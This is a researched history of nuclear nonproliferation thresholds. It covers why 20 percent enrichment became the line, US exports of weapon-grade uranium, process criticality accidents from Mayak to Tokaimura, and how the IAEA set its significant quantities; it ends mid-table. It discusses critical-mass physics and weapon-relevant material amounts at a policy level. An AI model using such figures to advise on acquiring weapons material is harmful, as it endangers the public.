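Uranium enriched to 10 percent was safe without any cap, but the limit was set higher for the sake of reactor performance. American research reactors ran on uranium enriched to 93 percent, and Hafstad's staff estimated how the same designs would perform at lower enrichment. Each kilogram of uranium-235 would come with more uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons, so the core would need extra uranium-235 to compensate. At 20 percent enrichment, it would need only 20 to 25 percent more than at 93 percent. At 10 percent, it might need two or three times as much, and the reactor would have to run at correspondingly higher power to give experimenters the same supply of neutrons, which would raise the cost considerably.

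According to the memorandum, the Materials Testing Reactor in Idaho, the most powerful of its examples, held 4.6 kilograms of uranium-235 and would need 5.75 kilograms with 20 percent enriched fuel. The total amount of uranium would increase far more. Each fuel assembly contained 214 grams of uranium at 93 percent enrichment and would need 1,085 grams at 20 percent, about five times as much in roughly the same space. The usual cast alloy of uranium and aluminium had not worked satisfactorily with that much uranium. A mixture of uranium oxide and aluminium powder looked suitable, but it had undergone only limited testing, and no American reactor yet ran on fuel enriched to between 10 and 20 percent.

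So the 20 percent figure came from the economics of research reactors, while concern about weapons led to the limit on quantity. Brown and Glaser read the memorandum the same way: the enrichment limit avoided a loss of reactor performance, and the quantity limit offset the risk this created. Hafstad did not regard 20 percent as essential. The memorandum proposed setting aside 100 kilograms of uranium-235 for the first reactors abroad, and said most of it could probably be supplied at 10 percent enrichment or less if necessary.

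### The smooth curve and the physical floor

Nothing sudden happens to uranium at 20 percent. The critical mass of the metal falls steeply as enrichment rises from low values, and then more gently, but it falls smoothly all the way. The reason lies in the neutron balance. In an unlimited block of metal no neutron can leak out, so k-effective depends only on what the block is made of. Physicists call this value k-infinity. For a lump of ordinary size:

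k-effective = k-infinity × fraction of neutrons that do not leak out

The lump is critical when the product is 1. If k-infinity is 1.25, the lump can lose 20 percent of its neutrons through the surface and still be critical, because 1.25 × 0.80 = 1. If k-infinity is 1.05, it can lose just under 5 percent, so it has to be much bigger. The required mass grows without limit as k-infinity approaches 1, and below 1 no amount of metal is enough.

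As enrichment rises, k-infinity rises and the critical mass falls. Both change gradually except near the lower limit of enrichment, where k-infinity is 1 and the critical mass becomes infinite. Hafstad's estimate of about 5 percent refers to this limit. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), five specialists in nuclear security and engineering writing in *Science*, put it at around 6 percent for metal at normal density, and add that the mass required just above it would be prohibitively large for a weapon.

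This floor applies to fast neutrons, which an explosive chain reaction depends on. Water slows neutrons, so uranium in water can go critical at much lower enrichments. Power-reactor fuel at 3 to 5 percent can therefore go critical in a reactor or a badly run chemical plant, but it cannot produce an explosive chain reaction.

A government that wanted to base its line on physics could have used this floor, below which no amount of uranium can sustain a fast chain reaction. Better measurements might move the estimate of the floor from 5 to 6 percent, but a committee could not change the floor itself. There is no such physical boundary at 20 percent. Uranium at 19.9 percent has almost the same critical mass as uranium at 20.1 percent, although the two fall into different legal classes.

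According to the Atomic Energy Commission memorandum, the amount of uranium-235 that a research reactor needs rises sharply in most designs once enrichment drops below about 20 percent. That gives fuel buyers a good reason to want 20 percent enrichment, but it has no bearing on whether a thief or a government could use the fuel in a weapon.

### How the cap disappeared

At first the United States wrote both parts of Hafstad's rule into its treaties. Its July 1955 agreement with Israel, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement for co-operation concerning civil uses of atomic energy* (1955), allowed Israel to hold at most 6 kilograms of uranium-235 at a time, in uranium enriched to no more than 20 percent. At 20 percent enrichment, that comes to 30 kilograms of uranium, almost exactly the figure in the memorandum.

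The treaty was already looser than the memorandum in two ways. It counted only what the AEC had supplied, while Hafstad's cap covered everything a country held. It also let the AEC supply whatever extra fuel it thought necessary to keep the reactor running while used fuel was cooling in Israel or fuel was in transit. The extra amount was meant to be temporary, because Israel had to return used fuel to the AEC, but the treaty set no numerical limit on it.

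The cap soon proved too low for the reactors that customers wanted. Hafstad had assumed that most customers would build very small reactors. According to Brown and Glaser, American companies instead sold several modelled on the Materials Testing Reactor. A typical early example produced 5 megawatts of heat and held 20 to 30 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent enrichment. One such core used nearly all of a country's allowance before any refuelling. Germany and Japan, which were planning more than one research facility, would quickly have exceeded it.

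In March 1958 the AEC gave up the enrichment limit as well. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, a progress report circulated that year by the National Security Council's executive secretary, records that the AEC had authorised exports of uranium enriched up to 90 percent for research and materials testing reactors. A few agreements had already allowed small amounts for materials testing, but the new permission was general. It required that no single core contain more than 8 kilograms of uranium-235 and that the buyer accept the comprehensive safeguards in US power reactor agreements.

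The report that Lay circulated favored highly enriched fuel because it would make reactors more efficient and economical, and because American manufacturers had found it hard to make sound fuel elements at 20 percent, a problem Hafstad's staff had hoped the oxide powder would solve. The report mentions no new finding that weapon-grade uranium was less dangerous than people had thought in 1954. Under Hafstad's rule, a buyer's promises had mattered less because the fuel itself would be of little use for a weapon. The AEC now allowed fuel of weapons quality and relied on safeguards to reveal or deter its misuse.

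A numerical limit remained, but it now applied to each core rather than each country, so a country with four reactors could have four cores, each up to the limit. The totals in the agreements were also rising. By mid-1958 Brazil had asked to double its allowance of uranium-235 from 6 to 12 kilograms, and Sweden had negotiated an increase to 200 kilograms, more than thirty times what Israel's treaty permitted. Nobody seems to have announced the end of the cap per country. Brown and Glaser write that the government quickly abandoned it and that people later forgot it.

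### Twenty years of weapon-grade exports

Highly enriched fuel then became the standard for American research reactors abroad, and operators converted most of the older ones to it. Exports reached almost 2.7 tonnes in 1967. By 1978, according to Brown and Glaser, the United States had exported almost 18 tonnes of HEU as fuel for research reactors.

Other official counts differ. The General Accounting Office's *Obstacles To U.S. Ability To Control And Track Weapons-Grade Uranium Supplied Abroad* (1982), an audit for the US Senate, reports that more than 16,000 kilograms had been sent to 43 countries since 1954. That is less than Brown and Glaser's figure for an earlier date. The audit also found that the government's central computer system for tracking these exports was incomplete and inaccurate, and that its intended users thought it unreliable, which may explain the difference.

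The NRC later tried to establish where all the material had gone. Hanks (2015), in *Disposition of Certain U.S. Exports of High Enriched Uranium*, summarises the result for exports between 1957 and 2012, which went to 35 countries and the IAEA:

| What became of the uranium | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Returned to the United States | 7,700 |
| Still held in 20 countries | 6,100 |
| Diluted to lower enrichment | 4,300 |
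| Consumed in reactors | 2,400 |
| Lost in waste | 500 |
| Not precisely reconciled | 1,600 |
| **Total exported** | **22,600** |

The unreconciled 7 percent is not necessarily missing. Hanks lists many gaps in the records, including transfers between countries, losses in processing, and American uranium that operators had mixed with uranium from elsewhere. But the uncertain amount is large compared with the IAEA's significant quantity for HEU, which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

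The government departments that commented on the 1982 audit thought the danger was modest. Most of the HEU had gone to close allies or to members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most of it had also been in a reactor, which makes uranium harder to recover, and few countries had plants that could recover it. These are fair points about the risk from governments, but they are less reassuring about the safeguards on which the 1958 policy relied. GAO learned that the IAEA was carrying out only half of its planned routine inspections, and that inspectors were visiting some research reactors with HEU fuel less than once a year, including a few that held significant quantities.

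### The exemption at home

American regulators adopted the 20 percent line for domestic plants while exporters were ignoring it. In the mid-1960s, according to Kemp and colleagues, the AEC organised a new study to give its domestic accounting and security requirements a technical basis. The security rules that eventually followed exempted any quantity of uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. In 1979 the NRC, which had taken over regulation of civil plants, used 20 percent as the lower limit for weapons-usable uranium in its physical protection rule.

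Hafstad had reserved the phrase "any quantity" for uranium up to 10 percent. The domestic rules extended the same treatment to 20 percent, without a cap like the one that had made 20 percent acceptable in 1954. The details remain classified, so Kemp and colleagues can only suggest likely reasons. Hardly anyone used uranium between 10 and 20 percent except in research reactors. A single reactor held too little to matter, and regulators thought it implausible that thieves would rob several at once. The industry representatives who shaped the AEC's outlook on safeguards also expected future reactors to run on plutonium, and uranium at 15 percent would have seemed a minor worry by comparison.

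If this reconstruction is right, the exemption made sense in the 1960s because of how little of the material existed and where it was. Neither fact was written into the rule, so the exemption would still apply if the amounts grew, as they would with the reactor fuels now in development. The advice from the weapons laboratory had not changed either. J. Carson Mark, who led the division at Los Alamos responsible for weapons design until 1973, told Congress in 1984 that uranium enriched to as little as 10 percent could be used in weapons.

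### The return to 20 percent

India's nuclear test in 1974 and a growing fear of terrorism led US officials to reexamine the fuel they had sent abroad. The Carter administration suspended HEU exports while it reviewed the policy. In April 1977, according to GAO, President Carter announced that the government would avoid new commitments to export significant quantities of HEU unless a project had exceptional merit and could not technically use less enriched fuel. The president would have to personally approve any supply of more than 15 kilograms.

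The administration did not want to stop supplying fuel altogether. The United States had obligations to its customers and made money from them, and officials thought a country with a reliable American supplier had less reason to build its own enrichment plant, which could also produce HEU. They planned instead to lower the enrichment of the fuel in most research reactors from 93 percent to 45 percent, and later to 20 percent.

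That brought back the manufacturing problem of 1954 and 1958. A reactor can run on less enriched fuel without growing much larger only if manufacturers can pack several times as much uranium into each fuel plate. In 1978 the United States set up the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors programme to develop such fuels. It restored the enrichment limit in Hafstad's rule for exports, but Brown and Glaser found that the government did not consider restoring the limit on quantity.

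The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which President Carter's government had promoted, gave the 20 percent line broader support. Between 1977 and 1980, it brought together dozens of countries to examine how civil nuclear power might contribute to the spread of weapons. Its working group on advanced fuel cycles and reactors also considered research reactors. More than 150 research reactors of significant power were then running on HEU in over 35 countries, according to a passage quoted in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The group recommended reducing enrichment preferably to 20 percent or less, with 45 percent as an intermediate step where necessary. It called the 20 percent level "internationally recognized to be a fully adequate isotopic barrier" to use in weapons. In August 1980, the IAEA followed with a guidebook for reactor operators, *Research Reactor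 Core Conversion from the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium*, whose foreword cites concern about proliferation as a reason for converting.

"Fully adequate" is a much stronger claim than anything in Hafstad's memorandum, where 20 percent was adequate only for a country that held less than about 31 kilograms. The working group cited international recognition for its claim but gave no calculation. That recognition was informal. Skjoldebrand, who coordinated the IAEA's technical contributions to the evaluation, wrote in the agency's *Bulletin* that the evaluation's results would not bind participating countries.

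The claim is easier to defend in context, because the group was writing about research reactors. A reactor with 20 or 30 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent is within Hafstad's cap or close to it, and weapon-grade fuel, the alternative in use at the time, was much worse for security. But the claim includes no limit on quantity, so a reader who didn't know the history could reasonably conclude that a hundred tonnes at 19 percent would be as harmless as a hundred grams.

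### The case for a convention

This does not make 20 percent a bad place for a line. If the curve has no step, any line above the physical minimum will be a convention, though some choices will work better than others.

An inspector can apply an enrichment limit without knowing what else a country owns, because a few grams from a well-mixed batch show whether the whole batch is above or below the limit. Hafstad's cap, by contrast, required a running total for each country, covering fresh fuel, fuel in the reactor, used fuel and anything bought from other suppliers. The United States could not keep a reliable total even of its own exports. This difference probably helps explain why the enrichment limit came back in 1978 and the cap did not.

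A shared limit is also useful regardless of exactly where it is set. If one supplier stopped at 15 percent and another at 25, buyers who wanted more highly enriched fuel would go to the second, and the first would be under pressure to raise its limit. Suppliers and buyers would have to negotiate the limit again for each new reactor. With one round figure in treaties, export licences and security rules, an official in any country can tell when a shipment needs special treatment, and a government that exceeds the limit cannot easily claim that it misunderstood.

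A line at 10 percent would have matched the advice from Los Alamos better, but it would have been much harder for reactor operators to meet. When fuel at 20 percent proved difficult to make, the AEC allowed them to use 90 percent. A 10 percent line would have required even denser fuel, or larger and more expensive reactors, so it seems unlikely to have lasted any longer. The 20 percent line returned alongside a programme to develop fuel that would let operators run their reactors within the limit.

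The 20 percent line divides a continuous range into two classes, which can mislead people into treating everything within a class alike. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium* (2001), a history of American production, describes all HEU as "weapons-usable", which puts uranium at 21 percent in the same class as uranium at 93 percent. Below the line, uranium at 19.75 percent shares the name "low-enriched" with power-reactor fuel at 4 percent, which is enriched too little to sustain an explosive chain reaction in any amount.

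Kemp and colleagues report that generations of nuclear professionals have mistaken 20 percent for a technical threshold between usable and unusable uranium. The mistake matters most when someone proposes to handle a lot of material just below the line, because an official who believes the line is a physical one has no reason to ask how many kilograms are involved. Hafstad's memorandum made quantity the deciding question for everything between 10 and 20 percent.

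## Process criticality accidents and the limits they broke, from 1953

The danger of handling uranium enriched to just under 20 percent also depends on the quantity. At Tokaimura in Japan in 1999, workers preparing reactor fuel put about 16.6 kilograms of uranium, enriched to 18.8 percent, into a tank with a limit of 2.4 kilograms. The uranium went critical, and two of the workers died. Export rules would class that uranium as low-enriched, but it contained a few kilograms of uranium-235, which was enough to go critical in water in a tank that wide.

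### Twenty-two accidents

*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes 22 accidents in plants that process fissile material, the last of them at Tokaimura. It separately lists 38 in experiments and research reactors, where physicists approach criticality on purpose. Of the 22, thirteen were in the Soviet Union or Russia, seven in the United States, and one each in Britain and Japan. The 22 accidents killed nine people, and three survivors lost limbs. As of October 2020, Tokaimura was still the most recent reported accident anywhere, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020).

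Of the 22 accidents, 21 involved a solution or slurry and one involved plutonium metal. None involved dry powder, and none happened in storage or transport. A solution can go critical with far less material than dry metal or powder, and it can leak into another vessel, settle or become more concentrated without anyone touching it. Stored containers mostly stay as they are. Transport rules require more layers of protection than McLaughlin and colleagues think a working plant could afford.

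Twelve of the accidents happened between January 1958 and July 1964, six in the United States and six in the Soviet Union. Both countries were expanding production fast, apparently without giving criticality matching attention. From 1965 to 1999 they had six more between them, or about one per country every twelve years. At first, nearly all the vessels in Soviet plants were wide enough to go critical, because wide vessels maximised production. By 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95 percent of them with safer shapes. McLaughlin and colleagues also credit specialist staff, new measurements and written standards for the decline. It is hard to say how much each change helped, because there were so few accidents and there is no count of how many operations the plants carried out.

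For decades, Western specialists could learn from only a minority of the accidents. The guide that Thomas edited in 1978 describes seven plant accidents, six American and one British, but Soviet plants had already had eleven. Schlesser's Los Alamos course did not include a history of the Russian accidents until its February 1997 revision. The known death toll from process accidents rose from two to seven when the Russian records came out.

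The Russian accounts rest on original notes and interviews with people who knew the events, and there is little else to check them against. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* compares rough reconstructions of 21 of the accidents with measured critical masses and finds most consistent. But *Systematics of Reconstructed Process Facility Criticality Accidents*, which covers the 21 cases before Tokaimura, concludes that the descriptions give too little information to justify detailed computer modelling.

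The list may also be incomplete. The earliest entry dates from March 1953 at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium complex in the Urals. Two operators saw plutonium solution foaming in a vessel and felt that the vessel was hot. They moved the solution to another vessel, diluted it and went on with their shift. Neither had any training in criticality, the building had no alarm, and they told nobody. An investigation began two days later, when one of them fell ill. He eventually lost both legs. A weaker burst there might well have gone unrecorded.

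### Y-12, 1958

The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, kept highly enriched uranium solution in vessels 12.7 centimetres across, narrow enough to prevent criticality. In June 1958, staff took three of these vessels apart and cleaned them for an inventory. Before using them again, operators had to fill them with water to check for leaks, then drain the water into a 208-litre drum. The drum was 55 centimetres across, too wide to hold uranium solution safely.

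Uranium solution had meanwhile been leaking into one of the vessels from a neighbouring wing that had already restarted. The night supervisor twice found solution in a nearby standpipe, and after the second time had another leaking valve closed. Nobody wrote this in the operating log, and accounts differ on whether the supervisor told the next shift. A day supervisor knew the vessels were freshly cleaned and so saw no need to check the level indicators. An operator tightened the valve to the other wing at about 13:30, after it had been leaking for many hours.

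When the operators opened the drain shortly before 14:00, the uranium solution flowed out ahead of the water. An operator with six years' experience stood beside the drum to watch for anything unusual, but he did not notice the yellow uranium nitrate solution, and investigators never learned why. At about 14:05 he saw yellow-brown fumes, stepped back, and saw a blue flash. The drum then contained 2.1 kilograms of uranium-235, nearly three times the mass that the later American standard allows for such a solution. Water kept flowing in, which at first raised k-effective further and then diluted the uranium until the reaction died out after about 20 minutes.

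Eight people received doses of 29 to 461 rem. All survived the immediate aftermath, and McLaughlin and colleagues think the prompt evacuation saved at least one life. The storage vessels met their diameter limit throughout, but that limit gave no protection once the solution left them. The only safeguards against uranium reaching the drum were a valve, which leaked, and the belief that cleaned vessels were empty.

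### Wood River Junction, 1964

United Nuclear opened a plant at Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, in March 1964 to recover highly enriched uranium from scrap. One step used the solvent trichloroethane to remove organic impurities from the uranium solution. Designers expected a charge of solvent to last at least six months, but it lasted about a week. Used solvent piled up, and the company wanted to recover the small amount of uranium in it.

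Operators recovered the uranium by shaking the solvent with sodium carbonate solution in narrow 11-litre bottles, which was slow. On 16 July a supervisor let one of them use a stirred vessel 46 centimetres wide instead, as long as the solvent contained no more than 800 parts per million of uranium. An operator on another shift also learned the method. The plant's licence did not cover washing the solvent by any method, and no regulator visited in the 131 days between the plant's opening and the accident.

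The limit of 800 parts per million was very cautious, at about a tenth of the concentration at which uranium-235 stays subcritical in a tank of any size. But on 23 July, staff clearing a blocked evaporator dissolved a plug of uranium crystals, producing a liquid with 256 grams of uranium per litre, a few hundred times the permitted concentration. They drained it into bottles that were correctly labelled but identical to those they used for solvent.

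The next evening an operator asked whether he should wash some solvent, and his supervisor said there was no need. The operator went ahead anyway, perhaps because he wanted an empty bottle, and picked up a bottle of concentrated solution by mistake. The vessel went critical when he had poured in nearly all of it. He received about 10,000 rad, a unit of absorbed radiation roughly comparable to the rem, and died 49 hours later. Investigators found the bottle's label on the floor near the cart he had used.

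An hour and a half after the accident, the plant superintendent and the shift supervisor went in to drain the vessel, and the superintendent switched off the stirrer. The stirring had kept a hollow in the middle of the liquid. As the hollow filled, the solution settled into a more compact shape and went critical again. The alarm was still sounding from the first burst, so neither man realised there had been a second. Analysts worked out what had happened only because the two men's doses, about 60 and 100 rad, were much too high for what they said they had done.

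The narrow bottles were safe for either liquid, so a mix-up could not cause an accident while operators did the washing in them. Once the work moved to a wide vessel, safety depended on the concentration alone, which the operator judged by how a bottle looked.

### Tokaimura and the drifting procedure

The JCO company mostly processed uranium enriched to 5 percent or less for power stations. In a small separate building, it occasionally processed uranium enriched to up to 20 percent for Joyo, an experimental reactor. To prevent criticality, the licensed procedure for that building required workers to dissolve the uranium in batches of 2.4 kilograms, each containing about 450 grams of uranium-235, and to put the solution into storage columns too narrow for it to go critical. The building also had a precipitation tank 45 centimetres wide, meant for a different product and for one batch at a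 time.

The US energy secretary sent three specialists to Japan, including Thomas McLaughlin. Their report, which was forwarded to the NRC, describes how the practice changed. In 1986 workers began dissolving uranium in steel buckets instead of the licensed dissolving vessel, which saved about an hour. They still put the solution into the narrow columns. Later the company wrote the buckets into its procedure, which also let six or seven batches accumulate in the columns. That many batches exceeded the mass limit in the licence, but the shape of the columns was enough to prevent an accident. In September 1999 the workers stopped using the columns too, and poured the solution through a funnel into the precipitation tank.

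Neither of the first two changes made an accident likely, but the second left the plant relying only on the shape of its vessels to prevent one. The third removed that safeguard. By then, the company had long treated collecting several batches in one place as normal.

The workers preferred the tank because it was easier to empty and had a stirrer to keep the product uniform. The tap under the columns was only about 10 centimetres above the floor, which made it hard to fill the product bottles. In a 1972 report, reprinted by Schlesser, Paxton had warned against "an awkward operation that invites improvisation" and urged designers to make the correct way of working the convenient one.

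Accounts differ on who approved the changes. According to France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, JCO's own safety group approved the first two, the second in 1996. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Review of the Tokai-mura Criticality Accident* (2000) reports that the manufacturing and quality assurance divisions approved a revised procedure that the safety division never reviewed. The two accounts may describe different revisions. The disagreement matters because it leaves unclear whether the company's safety review failed or the company avoided it. The company certainly avoided the government's review. Its spokesmen told the media that they had not submitted the revised procedure because they knew the regulator would refuse it.

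On 29 September three workers put four batches into the tank, four times its limit, and left it overnight without incident. The next morning they added two more batches, again without incident. At about 10:35, when they had nearly finished adding the seventh, the solution went critical. Until then, anyone judging by results would have concluded that the limit was far too strict.

The reaction went on for almost 20 hours, partly because the cooling-water jacket around the tank reflected neutrons back into it. Teams working in short turns had to drain the jacket from outside the building. The two workers at the tank received the equivalent of roughly 600 to 2,000 rem each and died 82 and 210 days later. Authorities evacuated about 200 residents, none of whom received more than 2.5 rem, and told some 310,000 people to stay indoors. The IAEA called the event "a serious industrial accident" that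 posed little risk off the site once it was under control.

The government's licensing review had found "no possibility of criticality accident occurrence due to malfunction and other failures". JCO therefore had no criticality alarm and no plan for such an accident, and the regulator had not inspected the plant since 1992. JCO had recently laid off about a third of its staff. Two of the three workers had never run the process, and the third had only a few months' experience with it. They were used to uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, which has different limits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission thinks they would probably not have taken the shortcut if they had understood the difference.

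### Were the numbers wrong?

McLaughlin and colleagues attribute none of the 22 accidents to a faulty calculation by a criticality analyst. The sizes of the breaches support them. In these five cases staff had a definite limit for the process or container involved:

| Plant and date | Limit | Amount present | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak, March 1953 | 500 g of plutonium | about 850 g | 1.7 |
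| Siberian Chemical Combine, January 1963 | 400 g of uranium | 2,520 g | 6.3 |
| Mayak, December 1965 | 300 g of uranium | about 2,200 g | 7 |
| Siberian Chemical Combine, December 1978 | One plutonium ingot | Four ingots, 10.7 kg | 4 |
| Tokaimura, September 1999 | 2.4 kg of uranium | about 16.6 kg | 7 |

The usual margin is 0.05 in k-effective, or about 15 percent of the critical mass. Doubling it would not have prevented an accident in which a worker put in six or seven times the permitted amount. Small breaches do not appear in the table because the margins kept them from causing accidents.

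The smallest breach was at Mayak in 1953. The vessel's limit was 500 grams of plutonium, well below the 825 grams or so that investigators estimated it needed to go critical. The operators ignored the limit and planned to transfer 624 grams, which would not have been enough to cause an accident by itself. But somebody had already put five litres of solution into the vessel without recording it, and the 224 grams of plutonium it contained brought the total to 848 grams. The deliberate breach had used up much of the margin meant to cover such a mistake.

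Still, the absence of faulty calculations from the list of accidents is weaker evidence than it sounds. If an analyst set a limit somewhat too high, the plant could run for decades without anyone noticing, provided that staff kept to the limit and the margin covered the error. The list includes only cases in which the system went critical, so it cannot show how many calculations were wrong.

A correct calculation can also stop applying when the equipment changes. At Novosibirsk in Russia, designers had calculated that two thin tanks would need more than 100 kilograms of uranium-235 to go critical. In May 1997 the tanks went critical with about 17 kilograms. They were supposed to be 10 centimetres thick, but had bulged to as much as 13.2, and over many years uranium had settled in them as a crust. The plant had approval for uranium at 36 percent enrichment, but had also switched to 90 percent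 without consulting the regulator.

In 1974, analysts at a fuel reprocessing plant in Idaho correctly saw that a certain chemical feed could cause an accident if it became too dilute, but they wrongly assumed that the feed would also have to stop flowing. The accident happened in October 1978 with the feed still running. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, the evaluation had concentrated too much on the physics of subcriticality and too little on assessing risk. This would ordinarily count as an analyst's mistake, though it was not an error in calculating k-effective. The arithmetic has apparently been reliable, more so than the assumptions fed into it.

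### Exact limits in the hands of staff

An exact limit helps only if staff know what is in the vessel. At the Siberian Chemical Combine in January 1963, a supervisor misread a laboratory result and recorded 18 grams of uranium per kilogram instead of about 180. An operator later telephoned the laboratory to check the dissolved material, but the laboratory read out the result for a different vessel. The solution in that vessel was ten times more dilute, so the result matched the supervisor's mistaken figure. At Mayak in 1965, the laboratory gave an operator the result for batch 1826 instead of batch 1726, and he recorded a uranium content of 0.32 percent instead of 44 percent. In both cases the operators had good reason to think they were keeping to their limits.

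Other staff knew they had exceeded a limit. At Mayak in December 1960, a vessel with a limit of 400 grams of plutonium had received 682 grams, and a production engineer changed its log to show 400. Because the limit was exact, it was obvious which figure would be accepted. The plutonium then moved to other vessels, the same engineer added more, and it went critical two days after the false entry.

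In December 1968, a shift supervisor at Mayak learned that a large tank of dilute solution contained about 480 grams of plutonium, 80 grams over its limit. At 0.6 grams per litre, the solution was far too dilute to go critical in any amount. But a layer of organic liquid was floating on top, and it had absorbed much more plutonium than the first sample indicated. To bring the tank back within its limit, the supervisor told two operators to move the organic liquid into a 60-litre vessel using improvised hoses and a glass bottle, a method the plant's rules strictly prohibited. The vessel went critical as one of them poured in the second bottleful.

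After everyone evacuated, the supervisor tricked a radiation officer into leaving him alone, went back to the vessel, and apparently tried to move it or pour its contents down a drain. This set off a larger burst, and he died about a month later. The operator lost both legs and a hand.

McLaughlin and colleagues blame at least one accident on a supervisor's excessive concern to get a process back within its limits before management found out. They recommend rules that encourage staff to report their own breaches and that err on the side of "learning more, not punishing more". Breaches of a bright-line limit are easy to identify, so staff who expect punishment have a strong reason to hide a breach or correct it in a hurry, and either can be more dangerous than the breach itself.

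### Double contingency, absent or assumed

McLaughlin and colleagues also found that no accident had a single cause. But in many of the accidents the failures were neither unlikely nor independent, so multiple causes do not show that the plants had double contingency.

Double contingency was essentially absent at Y-12 and Wood River Junction. At Y-12, once the drain was open, the only barriers between the uranium and the drum were a leaky valve and an unchecked assumption. At Wood River Junction, picking up the wrong one of two identical bottles was enough to cause the accident. Most of the accidents happened before the 1964 standard, so few of the designers involved had committed to providing double contingency.

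The licensed process at Tokaimura had two barriers, the batch limit and the narrow columns. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission described the protection as "compromised and lost". The barriers were never fully independent, because both needed workers to follow the procedure. The workers' single decision to collect the whole order in the tank defeated both.

At the Siberian Chemical Combine in 1978, each storage container could hold more than a critical mass of plutonium. The plant assumed that its staff were too skilled and disciplined to load a container to more than twice the general limit. Under pressure to finish, one operator asked a colleague for help, which the rules forbade. The colleague moved the wrong ingot, and the first operator carried on without checking. Because the two had different ideas of where things were, neither could act as a check on the other, and between them they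 put four ingots into a container meant for one.

The Idaho accident of 1978 involved the most safeguards. Water had leaked into a chemical supply tank for about a month before the column went critical. On paper, the plant had four ways to detect the leak, but all of them had failed by then. The tank's density alarm was out of order. A second alarm, shown on the next tank in the plant's drawings, had never been installed. The chart recorder that tracked the liquid level had run out of paper almost three weeks earlier. Staff should have taken samples before each transfer, but the copy of the procedure on the plant floor was an old one that did not mention sampling.

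### Breaches without an accident

Plants also break limits without causing a chain reaction, and how well they respond depends on whether staff look for the same fault elsewhere. In 1996, a year before the Novosibirsk accident, staff there opened a collection vessel and found a solid deposit of 5.5 kilograms, mostly uranium, that had been forming for more than ten years. They dissolved it but did not search downstream, in the pipes or in the two thin tanks where the accident later happened. The main reason was that the criticality limits for that equipment did not require anyone to monitor it for uranium.

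Uranium can still build up in equipment where nobody expects it. In 2016 Westinghouse found that a scrubber, which cleans exhaust gases, at its fuel plant in Columbia, South Carolina, held more uranium than the criticality limit allowed. No chain reaction had occurred. Los Alamos had paused work in its plutonium facility in 2013 because of weaknesses in its criticality safety programme, although no accident had prompted the decision.

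## How the IAEA set its significant quantities, 1967 to 1980

Uranium that settles unnoticed in a plant's pipes and filters is a problem for accounting as well as for criticality safety. It is still on the plant's books, but a stocktaking does not find it. An inspector who sees the shortfall cannot tell at once whether the uranium is stuck in the ductwork or has been diverted for use in a weapon, and needs some idea of how large a shortfall should raise an alarm.

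Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since March 1970, members without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. The agency's Board of Governors wrote a model agreement for them, usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), its published text, gives the objective of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", but defines neither "timely" nor "significant quantities".

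The omission mattered because the agreement requires the IAEA to state its conclusions as the amount of material unaccounted for in each accounting area over a given period, with the limits of accuracy. A finding of 6 kilograms, give or take 4, means little without a standard for how much missing material is significant.

The negotiators settled quantities only for exemptions. A state may ask the IAEA to exempt up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium, 20 tonnes of uranium depleted to 0.5 percent uranium-235 or less, and 20 tonnes of thorium, a metal from which reactors can make uranium-233. It may also ask to exempt 1 kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium, with the uranium counted on a sliding scale. For uranium at 20 percent or more, the state multiplies the weight by the enrichment. Below 20 percent, it multiplies the weight by five times the square of the enrichment. So 5 kilograms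 at 20 percent, 20 kilograms at 10 percent and 80 kilograms at 5 percent each use up the whole allowance. The two formulas give the same answer at exactly 20 percent, so the scale has no jump there, unlike the later significant quantities.

### Figures from a cost estimate

The main figures that eventually filled the gap predate the agreement. In December 1966 the UN General Assembly asked for a report on the effects of nuclear weapons and on what it would cost a country to acquire them. Twelve experts from twelve countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, India and Sweden, finished the report (A/6858) in October 1967. The UN published it in 1968 as *Effects of the Possible Use of Nuclear Weapons*.

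To estimate the price of a warhead, the experts needed to know how much fissile material went into one. They assumed about 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 to 95 percent, or about 8 kilograms of plutonium that was 95 percent plutonium-239. According to an annex, both figures came from a Swedish study made for the report, but the annex does not explain how they were derived. The experts left out uranium-233, which was still rare.

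A rough figure does little harm in a cost estimate. If both amounts were a third too high, the estimated cost of fissile material would also be about a third too high. The experts could still conclude that few countries could afford a nuclear force without giving up much else, because they expected aircraft and missiles to cost more than warheads in most cases. But the same error could lead an inspector to overlook enough material for a weapon.

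The IAEA's non-technical booklet *IAEA Safeguards* (1983) cites A/6858 as the source of its "threshold amounts", the quantities needed for a single explosive device. It lists 25 kilograms of uranium, 8 kilograms of plutonium and 8 kilograms of uranium-233, although the UN experts had given no figure for uranium-233.

### The values of 1977

The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of technical experts who advise the IAEA, had to turn these amounts into a working system. It was not well known. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky opened a December meeting on safeguards by saying he would like to find out what SAGSI was (NRC, 1977). Carl Bennett, its American member, replied that the Japanese had been its main sponsors and made it one of their conditions. Japan had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty the year before.

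SAGSI had already sent its estimates to the IAEA's director of safeguards in 1977, after working on the problem for several years, according to Cochran's (2005) *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. SAGSI described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the agency accepted them on that basis. The secretariat presented them to the Board in its safeguards report for 1977. In 1980 the IAEA included the provisional values in its first safeguards glossary, which was meant to help outsiders with the specialised vocabulary (IAEA 2002).

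They have not changed since. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, reproduces the table from the 2022 edition, which comes to this:

| Material | Class | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80 percent plutonium-238) | Direct-use | 8 kg of plutonium |
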